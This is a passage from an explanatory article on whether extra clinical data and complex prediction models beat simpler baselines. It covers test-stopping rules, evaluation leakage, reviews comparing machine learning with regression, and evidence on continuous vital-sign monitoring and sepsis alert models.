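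The heart disease data cover 303 patients. The first stage uses age, sex, type of chest pain and other resting measurements, the second adds an exercise test, and the third adds imaging and invasive findings.

| Stage | AUC | Decision loss | Cost of tests so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting measurements | 0.820 | 0.486 | 0 | 0.486 |
| Plus exercise test | 0.861 | 0.424 | 0.02 | 0.444 |
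| Plus imaging | 0.898 | 0.416 | 0.06 | 0.476 |

The exercise test and imaging each raise the AUC by about the same amount, but the exercise test lowers the decision loss by 0.062 and imaging lowers it by only a further 0.008. Imaging also adds a testing penalty of 0.04, which is larger than that reduction, so the doctor should act after the exercise test.

Imaging changes the decision for 12% of patients, but the changes largely cancel out. Per 1,000 patients, it prevents about 55 needless treatments and causes about nine more missed cases, which count as much as 46 needless treatments. If the probabilities were correct, extra information could not add missed cases that outweighed its benefit, so some of this may be noise from fitting models to about 200 patients. The net gain of 0.008 needless treatments avoided per patient is just as uncertain. Over all 303 patients, it equals 2.4 needless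 treatments avoided, or half of one missed case.

Foo and Chang chose the test burdens for illustration, but the heart disease result doesn't depend much on them. Imaging would be worthwhile only if its burden were below 0.008, or 1/125 of the burden of a needless treatment, and the burden of this invasive procedure is surely higher.

The result for diabetes is much closer. The data describe 768 women, and the first stage uses only glucose, body mass index and age. Adding the number of pregnancies and family history reduces the decision loss by 0.009, from 0.446 to 0.437, but costs 0.01, so Foo and Chang recommend stopping after the first stage. If asking those questions cost 0.008, the recommendation would reverse. The final stage, which adds blood pressure, skin thickness and insulin, can be ruled out with more confidence because it increases the decision loss to 0.448 even before counting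 its cost.

In the breast cancer data, collecting every measurement gives the best result, even after counting the cost of testing. The decision loss falls from 0.154 to 0.142 and then to 0.086 as measurements are added, and the totals with testing costs are 0.154, 0.152 and 0.116. But all 30 measurements come from digitised images of a single needle sample. They are the average, the variability and the most extreme values of the same ten features of the cell nuclei. A laboratory with software that measures every nucleus could presumably calculate all 30 at once, so stopping early would save little.

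### Intensive care

The fourth data set contains 2,359 intensive care admissions, of which 8.6% ended in death. Foo and Chang count a missed death as ten times as bad as a needless escalation of care, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the death rate without a model.

| Data used | AUC | False-positive rate | Decision loss | Total with test costs |
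|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs over 24 hours | 0.699 | 99.4% | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Plus 16 laboratory values | 0.731 | 97.9% | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Plus age, sex, unit type, height and weight | 0.770 | 87.4% | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Escalate everyone | – | 100% | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Escalate nobody | – | 0% | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The last stage, which adds a patient's age, sex, unit, height and weight, reversed 11% of decisions, and Foo and Chang conclude that the full information is worth waiting for. But the hospital knows these details at admission, so it doesn't have to wait for them. Anyone who considered only the next stage would have stopped at the vital signs, because the laboratory values raise the total only from 0.918 to 0.921, and so would have missed the last stage.

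Foo and Chang acknowledge that they ordered the stages by predictive value, not by time. In an appendix, they move the five admission facts to the first stage, alongside the vital signs. This raises the first-stage AUC to about 0.74 or 0.75, higher than vital signs and laboratory values achieve together. They report that the full set still has the lowest total cost, but they give no losses for this order. As they describe it, the second stage already contains all 29 variables, so the third adds none. It remains unclear whether the laboratory values are worth ordering once the doctor knows the patient's age and the other admission facts.

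The losses in the table also suggest that the predictions are badly calibrated. At the first two stages, the hospital would do better to ignore the model and escalate nobody. Foo and Chang's figures for the average distance between predicted risk and the threshold imply that the first model predicts a risk of death of about 44% for the average patient, roughly five times the real rate. Their explanation for the false alarms, that vital signs can't identify low-risk patients, is incomplete, because a model with no data could predict the real rate of 8.6% for everyone, which is below the threshold, and lose only 0.860. Much of the improvement at the last stage may therefore come from less exaggerated predictions, and recalibrating the first model might have achieved that without more data.

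### The same test for two different people

Foo and Chang's rule is about one patient, but they note that their results are averages over a whole data set. "Stop after the exercise test" is still one policy for everybody. A doctor would want to know which patients are in the 12% whose treatment would change because of imaging.

The rule does identify some patients who aren't worth testing. Even a perfect test can't reduce expected loss by more than the expected loss of acting now. If the loss is 0.04 for imaging, 5 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment, imaging isn't worthwhile for anyone whose risk is below 0.8% (5 × 0.008 = 0.04) or above 96%. Real tests make mistakes, so the range of patients worth testing is narrower.

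In *Personalized Evaluation of Biomarker Value*, Huang and Laber (2014) estimate the value of a marker for a particular person. Their example uses serum creatinine, a blood measurement, to guide treatment of renal artery stenosis, a narrowing of the arteries to the kidneys. They fitted their models to data from 426 patients with high blood pressure and assumed a treatment that reduces the risk of disease by 30%. Each patient rates the harm of the treatment as a percentage of the harm of the disease, and should accept the treatment if it lowers their risk by more than that many percentage points.

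| | Man of 33, smoker | Woman of 65, vascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the blood test | 15.7% | 38.3% |
| Reduction from treatment | 4.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Value of the test if treatment is 5% as bad as the disease | 0.007 (0.0004 to 0.068) | 0.0001 (0 to 0.005) |
| Value of the test if treatment is 15% as bad | 0.002 (0 to 0.012) | 0.022 (0.002 to 0.083) |

(The values are in cases of disease avoided per test, with 95% confidence intervals.)

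If both patients consider the treatment 5% as bad as the disease, the test is worth 70 times as much to the man as to the woman. His expected reduction of 4.7 points is so close to the 5-point threshold that the result could easily change his decision, whereas she should accept treatment almost regardless of the result. If they consider the treatment 15% as bad, the test is worth eleven times as much to the woman as to the man. A population average would not show either of these differences.

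However, the confidence intervals are too wide for either patient to rely on these numbers. For the man at 5%, the estimate is one case avoided for every 143 people like him who have the test, but the interval runs from 15 to 2,500. Tailoring data collection to individuals requires far more data than choosing one policy for everyone, because each estimate depends on the few patients who resemble that individual.

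Bingham tested a rule that decides separately for each patient when to stop testing. Across 12,000 intensive care patients, tests cost an average of $22.10 per patient under the rule, compared with $74 if the hospital ordered every test. Macro-F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity and gives deaths and survivals equal weight, was 0.625 with the rule and 0.671 with every test. Bingham presents this as a gain in cost-efficiency, but macro-F1 doesn't show how many more deaths the rule missed or what each missed death costs, and both are needed to judge whether saving $52 a patient justifies the lower score.

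### Sending on only the suspicious cases

A cascade is a simple stopping rule that needs no separate calculation for each patient. A cheap monitor scores every case, and only cases above a chosen score go on to an expensive one. Bilgic and Getoor calculate the average cost of any such plan by adding up the cost of each path through it, weighted by the share of cases that take that path. A cascade has two paths. If the first monitor costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share s of cases goes on to the second, then

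mean cost = (1 − s) × c₁ + s × (c₁ + c₂) = c₁ + s × c₂

If test A costs 2, test B costs 4, and B is run only for the 60% of patients with a positive A, the average cost per patient is 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4, instead of 6 for running both tests on everyone. Skipping B after a negative A loses nothing, because B's result cannot change the decision for those patients.

Usually the first monitor ends data collection for some cases that the second would have caught, so the cascade misses them. A cascade's sensitivity is the share of events that the first monitor passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the second flags, so it can't exceed the first monitor's sensitivity. In the invented hospital, the admission model flags 220 of every 1,000 patients, including 30 of the 50 who deteriorate. If the hospital streamed data only from those 220, it would catch at most 30 of the 50, compared with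 35 if it streamed data from everyone.

The hospital can reduce this loss by lowering the admission model's alarm level. Suppose it streams data from the 400 patients with the highest admission scores, and the streaming model flags 31 who deteriorate and 150 who do not. The admission score adds no cost because the hospital already has the data, so the running cost falls from $12 to 0.4 × $12 = $4.80 a patient. Net benefit falls from 0.0150 to 0.0143, a loss worth $3.33 a patient when a true positive is worth $5,000. The cascade is therefore better by almost $4 a patient, and the hospital breaks even at about 4,500 patients a year instead of 5,400. If a true positive were worth more than $10,800 and the threshold stayed at 10%, streaming data from everyone would be better.

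The hospital could save more by applying the stopping rule to admission scores. Some patients may score so high that a nurse should respond whatever the sensors show, so the hospital could send the nurse at once and stream data only from patients with intermediate scores. It should also stream data from a random sample of low-scoring patients, because otherwise it can't tell how many of their deteriorations the streaming model would have caught.

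## How can a comparison make the complex model look better than it is?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the gain between two models is real. If a flaw in the evaluation accounted for three of the five extra patients that the streaming model finds in the invented hospital, the gain would be worth about $16 a patient instead of $31, and break-even would rise from 5,400 patients a year to 28,000. Common flaws tend to favour the complex model, because a flexible model with hundreds of inputs can fit patterns that exist only in the test.

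### A clock in place of clinical data

Hendel (2026), in the preprint *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, studied the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using public intensive care records in which each row describes one patient during one hour. The task was to predict whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours in patients whose records were not used in training.

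| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinical values and measurement counts, no clock | 0.681 |
| Hour of stay only | 0.728 |
| Hour of stay and measurement counts | 0.761 |
| Hour of stay, measurement counts and clinical values | 0.779 |

The measurement counts are the number of times staff measured each quantity in the previous six hours. They don't include any results, so the third row is a content-free baseline. The vital sign and blood test results add 0.018 to what the clock and the counts already provide, but a reader who saw only the 0.779 would credit them with most of the improvement over guessing.

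Time spent in intensive care is probably a useful predictor because patients who are still there after several days are sicker than those who have left, and have had longer to catch an infection. The hospital already records how long each patient has been there, so it doesn't need a complex model to get this information.

Baker's approximation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If sepsis follows 5% of the scored hours (an invented figure), the full model needs at least 45 hours of data for each net true positive when compared with guessing, but at least 640 hours when compared with the clock and the counts.

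Measurement counts carry information because people decide when to measure. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, it compared how well the result and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the same test was last done) predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing predicted better than the result in 118 of the 174 tests for which either improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

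White blood cell counts are an example. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, but 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well, so a 4 am test is a sign that someone was already worried about the patient.

The models in this study were deliberately crude, and Agniel and colleagues warn that some test results do vary with the time of day. Part of the pattern also comes from mixing inpatients with people who had a routine check-up. The test results were still useful, since combining them with timing gave the best model for 127 of the 210 tests they could study in pairs. But if a monitor raises an alarm largely because a doctor has ordered more tests, it alerts staff to something they already suspect.

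### The same patient in training and test data

Hourly data contain many rows from each patient. If a researcher shuffles the rows before splitting them into training and test sets, most patients end up in both sets, along with their outcomes. When sepsis begins at hour 40, for example, all twelve rows from hour 28 to hour 39 have the label "sepsis within 12 hours". A model fitted to six of those rows can classify the other six correctly just because they look alike, but that similarity doesn't help it classify a new patient's rows.

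How closely a patient's rows resemble each other depends on how the researcher fills in missing values. A laboratory may measure creatinine once a day, which leaves most hours blank. Researchers often carry the last result forward until the next one. A patient with a creatinine of 1.37 and a platelet count of 212 then has the same two numbers in row after row. Few other patients share that pair, and with a few dozen tests the combination can identify the patient.

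Hendel measured this directly with a classifier that predicted whether two rows came from the same patient, 6 to 24 hours apart, or from two different patients. Its AUC was 0.916 with blanks left as they were, 0.993 with values carried forward, and 0.879 with only the counts and no results.

Hendel tested how this affects sepsis prediction by scoring the same test rows with models trained with and without other rows from the same patients. The training sets had the same number of rows with each outcome.

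| AUC for sepsis within 12 hours | Patients in both sets | Patients held out |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks left as they were | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Values carried forward | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Apparent gain | 0.163 | 0.046 |

Over 70% of the apparent gain disappears once the patients are held out. The same thing happened in a second set of records, with death in hospital as the outcome, where the gain shrank from 0.150 to 0.068. (The two sets share a source hospital, so this is less independent than it sounds.)

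The overlap in patients can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong method for filling in missing values. Hendel compared carrying earlier values forward with predicting the missing ones by regression. Carrying values forward scored 0.079 better when the training and test data shared patients, but the two methods did almost equally well when the test patients were held out of training.

A ward might reasonably use a patient's first two days to help predict the third. Hendel therefore ran a version that added a test patient's earlier hours to the training data only if the outcomes of those hours were already known at the time of prediction. The inflation disappeared because none of those hours had been followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so they gave the model no positive rows to match. The inflation in the shuffled version came from training on hours and outcomes that no hospital could have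 had yet.

Splitting the data by date can also leave the same patient in both the training and test sets. In Hendel's hard drive and mortgage records, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans appeared on both sides of a date split, and the overlap still raised the AUC by about 0.04. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the model will later score the same drives or new ones.

A score far above earlier results is a good reason to look for leakage. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth, finds that regression on a few facts reaches an AUC of 0.62 to 0.73. According to the review, a score of 0.97 for the same outcome is a sign that the model either predicts something easier or uses information it should not have.

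### A gain that depends on local habits

If a model will be used at another hospital, testing it on held-out patients from the original hospital is not enough. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, comparing three sets of inputs. The smallest consisted mainly of the latest value of each measurement. The second added trajectories, which summarized the severity, variability and direction of the readings. The largest also included observation patterns, such as how often and when staff took each measurement. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients at a single institution, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients in 204 hospitals.

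| AUC | Same institution, later patients | 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved predictions both in the original setting and in the 204 other hospitals, but observation patterns helped only in the original setting. Pike's main measure was log loss, which is higher when a model gave less probability to what happened. Adding observation patterns had no clear effect on log loss in the 204 hospitals (change of +0.00106, 95% confidence interval −0.00087 to +0.00355). When every hospital counted equally, regardless of size, the richest model was slightly but clearly worse than the one with trajectories alone.

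Models trained on the many hospitals did benefit from the patterns, both in hospitals held out of training and when applied to the single institution. They still benefited when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Pike's explanation is that variety in measurement practice matters more than the number of patients. This seems plausible, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

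Pike also deleted measurements at random to imitate a hospital that measures less often. In models trained on the many hospitals, observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.0040 on complete records. This advantage almost disappeared when half the measurements were deleted, and with three quarters deleted the patterns raised log loss by 0.0050. Retraining on equally thinned records brought the advantage back to 0.0038 and 0.0041, respectively. But the retrained models did worse on complete records than the original models, by 0.0035 and 0.0175. The larger loss is about four times the advantage that retraining restored. All these tests used the multi-hospital data, so they don't show that retraining would restore the single-institution model's performance after a move to another hospital.

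The buyer has to keep paying for someone to notice when the ward's habits change and refit the model. Installing continuous sensors may be one such change, because once a machine records every patient's pulse every minute, the number of readings no longer shows which patients the nurses were worried about. A model that relied on those counts could lose some of its accuracy as soon as the sensors are in use, even though they provide better data.

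The trajectory result favours complex monitors. The gain from trajectories held after the move, and it came from readings the hospitals had already taken, so the extra cost is mostly computation. But the simplest model in the table used the latest values at 48 hours, so the table doesn't show the gain over an admission-time baseline, which could be larger or smaller.

### A baseline that nobody tuned

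Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually spend far more time on it than on the comparison. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines how this affects published results. It covers 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Of these, 58 studies had AUCs that could be compared, 282 pairs in total.

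They checked each pair of models for five warning signs. One was a biased or unclear method of testing. The other four were differences in how the two models were treated: whether the data had been used to select variables beforehand, how continuous measurements were handled, which predictors were available, and what corrections were made for rare outcomes.

In the 137 pairs with at least one warning sign, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which is equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 pairs without any, the average difference was 0.00. The review did not prove the two methods equal, because the 95% confidence interval, from −0.18 to 0.18, means either could be ahead by about 0.03 in AUC when the other's AUC is near 0.75.

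The way these studies fitted regression may explain why it did worse. Only seven of the 71 studies checked whether a predictor's effect followed a curve. Without that check, regression misses patterns such as the danger of both very low and very high body temperatures, which a decision tree detects automatically. If the tree then predicts better, adding one term to the regression may be enough to match it. Twenty studies also cut at least some continuous measurements into categories before fitting the regression, which throws information away.

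The testing was also biased or too unclear to judge in 48 studies, often because researchers had chosen variables or settings using all the data, including the cases they later used to test the model.

The review is old for this field. It covered small tabular datasets (the median study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors) and left out images and signals. More recent reviews mostly agree with it where both methods were tested on the same patients. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (2026) found 28 such comparisons in kidney transplantation. The median advantage of machine learning was 0.01, with half of the results between −0.02 and 0.03 and a full range of −0.15 to 0.20. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning, a difference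 that chance could easily explain.

A single careful study, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), found a similar result. It tested all the models on the same held-out cases, which were not used in any modelling decision. A logistic regression did about as well as an ensemble of four models.

Reviews that report a clear win for machine learning tend to compare models tested under different conditions. *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* (2025) gives pooled figures of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for regression, but these come from different studies with different patients. The same is true of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), which gives 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression and includes only two machine-learning models. (An anastomotic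 leak is a failure of the join a surgeon makes in the gut.) *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) covers more than 18 groups of diseases and puts logistic regression at roughly 0.78 to 0.80 and boosted decision trees at 0.83 to 0.87. It cautions that disease, sample size, inputs and testing method change from study to study, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithm.

*Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it pools direct comparisons, and it finds machine learning ahead by 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). But in three of its five studies the baseline was tumour staging, which classifies a cancer by its size and spread. Staging isn't designed to use everything in a patient's record, so part of the gain may come from the additional data rather than the algorithm.

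Complex algorithms can still be worth using. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) found that regression was often competitive and needed much less computation, but that more complex methods tended to show greater potential on larger data sets. It also found that the tuning criterion could change the ranking of the models. A hospital that is offered a new algorithm for the same table of data should probably expect a gain of about 0.01 until a test on its own patients shows otherwise.

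### A protocol for a fair comparison

A hospital can ask for the following before it looks at any price.

1. Score the same cases with both models. If the streaming model can't score patients whose sensor fell off, count them as patients it failed to flag. Dropping them from the test would hide a weakness that the ward will have to live with.

2. Fix the moment of prediction. Both models should make their predictions for the same hours, using only what was on file by then. Anything known at admission belongs to the baseline. Foo and Chang's intensive care example, where age entered only at the last stage, shows how easily later data can get the credit for earlier facts.

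3. Tune the static baseline. Give it curves where the risk is curved and recalibrate it to the local population. Search for its settings as thoroughly as for the complex model's, and make every choice for either model without looking at the test cases.

4. Add a content-free baseline, such as hour of stay and measurement counts, or the number of steps so far for an AI agent. Then combine it with the static one. An admission score that also takes account of elapsed time costs almost nothing extra, so this combination is what the expensive model really has to beat.

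5. Hold out whole units. For a model that will score new patients, no patient should appear in both training and test data. If the model will be sold to other hospitals, hold out entire hospitals, preferably including some that measure less often.

6. Put an interval on the difference. Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, score both models on it and record the gap, then repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. Two separate intervals are a poor substitute, because the same patients tend to be difficult for both models, and the separate intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better. Where the evaluation covers many hospitals, draw hospitals instead of patients, as Pike did.

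The gap between the models should be measured in net benefit at the hospital's own threshold, with AUC as a fallback. Even when the gain is clearly above zero, it can be too uncertain to settle whether the complex model is worth buying. In Hendel's sepsis data, the 0.018 gain in AUC from adding clinical values ranged from 0.008 to 0.026 over repeated samples. If sepsis again follows 5% of scored hours, Baker's minimum ranges from about 1,450 hours of data per net true positive at the smallest gain to 440 at the largest. At a hypothetical $5 an hour for collecting and processing the clinical values, each net true positive would cost at least $7,250 or $2,200, respectively. A hospital that values a true positive at $5,000 could not tell from these data whether to buy the model.

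## Does continuous patient monitoring beat what was known at admission?

Readings taken after admission usually improve the prediction, but much of the improvement comes from data the hospital already has. The evidence that patients do better with round-the-clock sensors is weaker.

Few studies compare a new model with a baseline that uses only what was known at admission. Most use an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A widely used one is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out without a computer after each round of measurements. Because such a score uses data from after admission, it is usually harder to beat than a score calculated once on arrival.

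Sensors could catch problems that arise between rounds, which on most wards are four to eight hours apart. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring*, a 2025 study of one such device, cites research in which periodic checks missed more than 80% of episodes of low blood oxygen or low blood pressure. However, most of the episodes a sensor catches may resolve on their own, without the patient deteriorating.

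### Trends in readings the ward already takes

A patient's earlier readings are the easiest information to add to a model. A ward that takes the pulse three times a day already has them, so using them takes only a little computation.

Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019), in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, screened 7,366 references and found only two studies that met their criteria. Churpek and colleagues ran the larger one, which covered 269,999 admissions at five Illinois hospitals. They predicted death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care from one vital sign at a time, first using only the current value and then adding earlier values. Adding the slope of the last six readings raised the AUC by 0.013 on average. Adding the change since the previous reading lowered it by 0.002, perhaps because two readings a few hours apart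 differ mostly by noise. Breathing rate gave the best result, and adding the highest earlier rate raised its AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. The smaller study found no statistically significant trends.

Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, followed 11,331 patients who stayed at least three days on general wards in three Finnish hospitals. Among the 110 who died between days 4 and 7, the median NEWS rose from 5 on the first day to 6 on the third. Among the survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1. The gap between the medians widened from 3.5 points to 5, but most of it was there on the first day. Loisa and colleagues tested whether trends in the score are associated with mortality, but not whether adding the next two days' scores improves on a prediction from the first day's score alone.

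Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022) report a larger gain in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs*. They predicted cardiac arrest at a community hospital in Taiwan from five vital signs that staff recorded two or three times a day. With the latest eight hours of readings, the best method had an AUC of 0.73, and their neural network had 0.69. With 48 hours of readings, the network reached 0.81. An older, simple score had an AUC of 0.65.

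However, the test data contained only 37 arrests. By a rough calculation, chance could move each of these AUCs by about 0.08 in either direction, which is as large as the gain from 0.73 to 0.81. A hospital could cheaply repeat the test on its own records, and probably should before it buys any sensors.

### A reading every minute

*Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,529 admissions on two wards of a Dutch university hospital, where patients wore a device that recorded their vital signs every minute. In 106 admissions there was an escalation of care, defined as a call to the hospital's emergency team, an unplanned move to intensive care, emergency surgery, or death on the ward. Peelen and colleagues compared the warnings from the ward's usual early warning score, calculated at intervals, with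 those a commercial algorithm would have given from the minute-by-minute data.

| | Periodic score | Minute-by-minute algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations with a warning (of 106) | 54 | 58 |
| False warnings | 1,072 | 8,726 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Warnings per patient per day | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Median warning time | 5.2 hours | 8.3 hours |

The algorithm caught four more escalations but gave 7,654 more false warnings, or about 1,900 for each extra catch. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a patient (an invented figure), each extra catch takes about 320 hours of nursing time. This is worthwhile only for a ward whose threshold probability is around 0.05%. The difference of four catches could also easily be due to chance.

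Alarm fatigue, in which staff get so many false alarms that they answer late or stop answering, could wipe out even this gain. A 30-bed ward would go from about four warnings a day to about thirty. If nurses then ignored one warning in ten, they would respond to 52 of the 106 escalations, fewer than the periodic score finds. Net benefit doesn't capture this effect, because it is calculated as if staff responded the same way however many alarms they got.

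The longer warning may be worth more than the four extra detections. But the difference in warning time could be due to chance (p = 0.074), and it helps only if staff can do something with eight hours' warning that they can't do with five.

Peelen and colleagues reasonably think their design understates the value of continuous data. Nurses acted on the periodic score during the study, and that score used readings from the sensors, so the baseline already benefited from the new equipment. The comparison also changes both the inputs and the frequency of measurement. The algorithm used four vital signs, while the ward's score also included consciousness and whether the patient was receiving oxygen. Some of the false warnings may come from the missing inputs and not from the frequency of measurement. Running the ward's own score on the minute-by-minute data would help separate the two effects.

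The same data suggest that a nurse could check once a shift how much of the time a patient's readings were above the alarm level, instead of answering each alarm. Patients who later needed an escalation spent a median of 2.4% of their monitored time above that level, compared with 0.8% for those who went home without one. In the last three days before an escalation, the median share rose from 0% to 1.4% and then to 5.2%. The distributions overlap a great deal, though, and nobody has yet shown how well a rule based on this share would work on new patients.

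Any monitor of this kind will miss some deteriorations. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a randomised trial in surgical patients, cites a finding that 59% of patients have at least one abnormal vital sign in the hours before their heart or breathing stops. The other 41% have none. Both methods in the Dutch study missed a similar share of deteriorations.

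### Elaborate models on the full record

A hospital can also keep the same measurements and buy a better algorithm to analyze the patient's electronic record. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of one American health system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. Three of the scores were commercial AI products: eCART, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record software that many American hospitals use. The others were simple sums of points, including NEWS and the older MEWS.

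The table uses the higher of the study's two alarm levels. Its last column applies the net benefit formula at a 10% threshold, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

| | AUC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught (of 16,693) | Net true positives per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 24.6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 18.6 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 15.8 |
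| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 15.4 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 14.6 |

At these alarm levels, a hospital with a 10% threshold should prefer NEWS to the Epic index even if the index is free. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 validation study, software recalculates the index every 15 minutes, and Epic has not published how the index works. More frequent calculation and a more complex algorithm evidently don't guarantee better predictions than NEWS, which is a sum of points.

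eCART is a different matter. It gains 6.0 net true positives per 1,000 stays over NEWS, or one for every 167 stays. If a true positive is worth $5,000, as in the invented hospital, that comes to about $30 a stay. Most of the data are already in the record, so the cost would be mainly the licence, the connection to the hospital's systems and someone to maintain it. At the lower alarm level the two scores caught almost the same number of deteriorations, but eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients. Reducing alarms on that scale is probably worth more to a ward than a few extra catches.

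One of the paper's affiliations is AgileMD, which markets eCART, so a buyer would want independent confirmation. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, by the model's developers, found lower AUCs for both scores but nearly the same gap between them (0.834 against 0.766).

In the study, the median warning time at the higher alarm level was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as a warning of zero hours. The Rothman Index caught fewer than half of the deteriorations, so its median had to be zero, however early its successful warnings came. Warning times are comparable only between monitors that raise about the same number of alarms, because a lower alarm level lengthens the warning for any score. At the lower level, NEWS gave a median of 31 hours and eCART 22, but NEWS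 flagged over 50% more patients than eCART.

A longer warning isn't always better. Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows the ideal warning time, and that earlier research suggests patients benefit from reaching intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. An alarm a day ahead may be useful for changing a drug, but a nurse who finds the patient looking well may not act on it.

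### Sepsis alarms and what doctors already suspect

In 2018, Epic released a model for predicting sepsis that used a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, reports that outside tests found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Counts of blood tests have the same problem. To measure how much a sepsis alarm adds, a researcher has to discard every prediction made after staff began to act.

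*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) did this for the second version, which Epic released in 2022. That version combines many decision trees, and each hospital tunes it on its own past patients. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Wong and colleagues took the earliest order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture as the moment staff first suspected sepsis.

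| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all predictions before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, only predictions before staff suspected it | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before staff suspected it | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Precision when catching 60% of cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

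The new model kept most of its accuracy. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and roughly half the new model's precision.

The last row weakens the result. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour of a visit when the patient had no blood count yet, and it dropped patients who developed sepsis in that hour. Counting these patients as missed, since the monitor could not flag them, lowers the sensitivity from 60% to between 42% (Michigan) and 54% (Emory).

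The precision in the table is also for whole visits, so an alarm counts as correct if sepsis follows at any time before discharge. A nurse answering an alarm wants to know about the next few hours. For sepsis within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the alarm level were correct, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one case. The software issues a new score every 15 minutes, so many of these high scores are repeats for the same patient, and hospitals can silence the repeats for some hours after the first alarm.

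Wong and colleagues compared the new model with the old one, which is a weak baseline. At Michigan, the new model predicted sepsis within 12 hours with an AUC of 0.75. In Hendel's intensive care data, predictions from the hour of the stay and the measurement counts had about the same AUC on a similar task. The patients and definitions differ, so this doesn't show that those simple inputs would match the model at Michigan, but the hospital could easily check.

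The alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so each hospital that buys the model has to pay for a local test rather than copy another hospital's threshold.

### Where later readings do help

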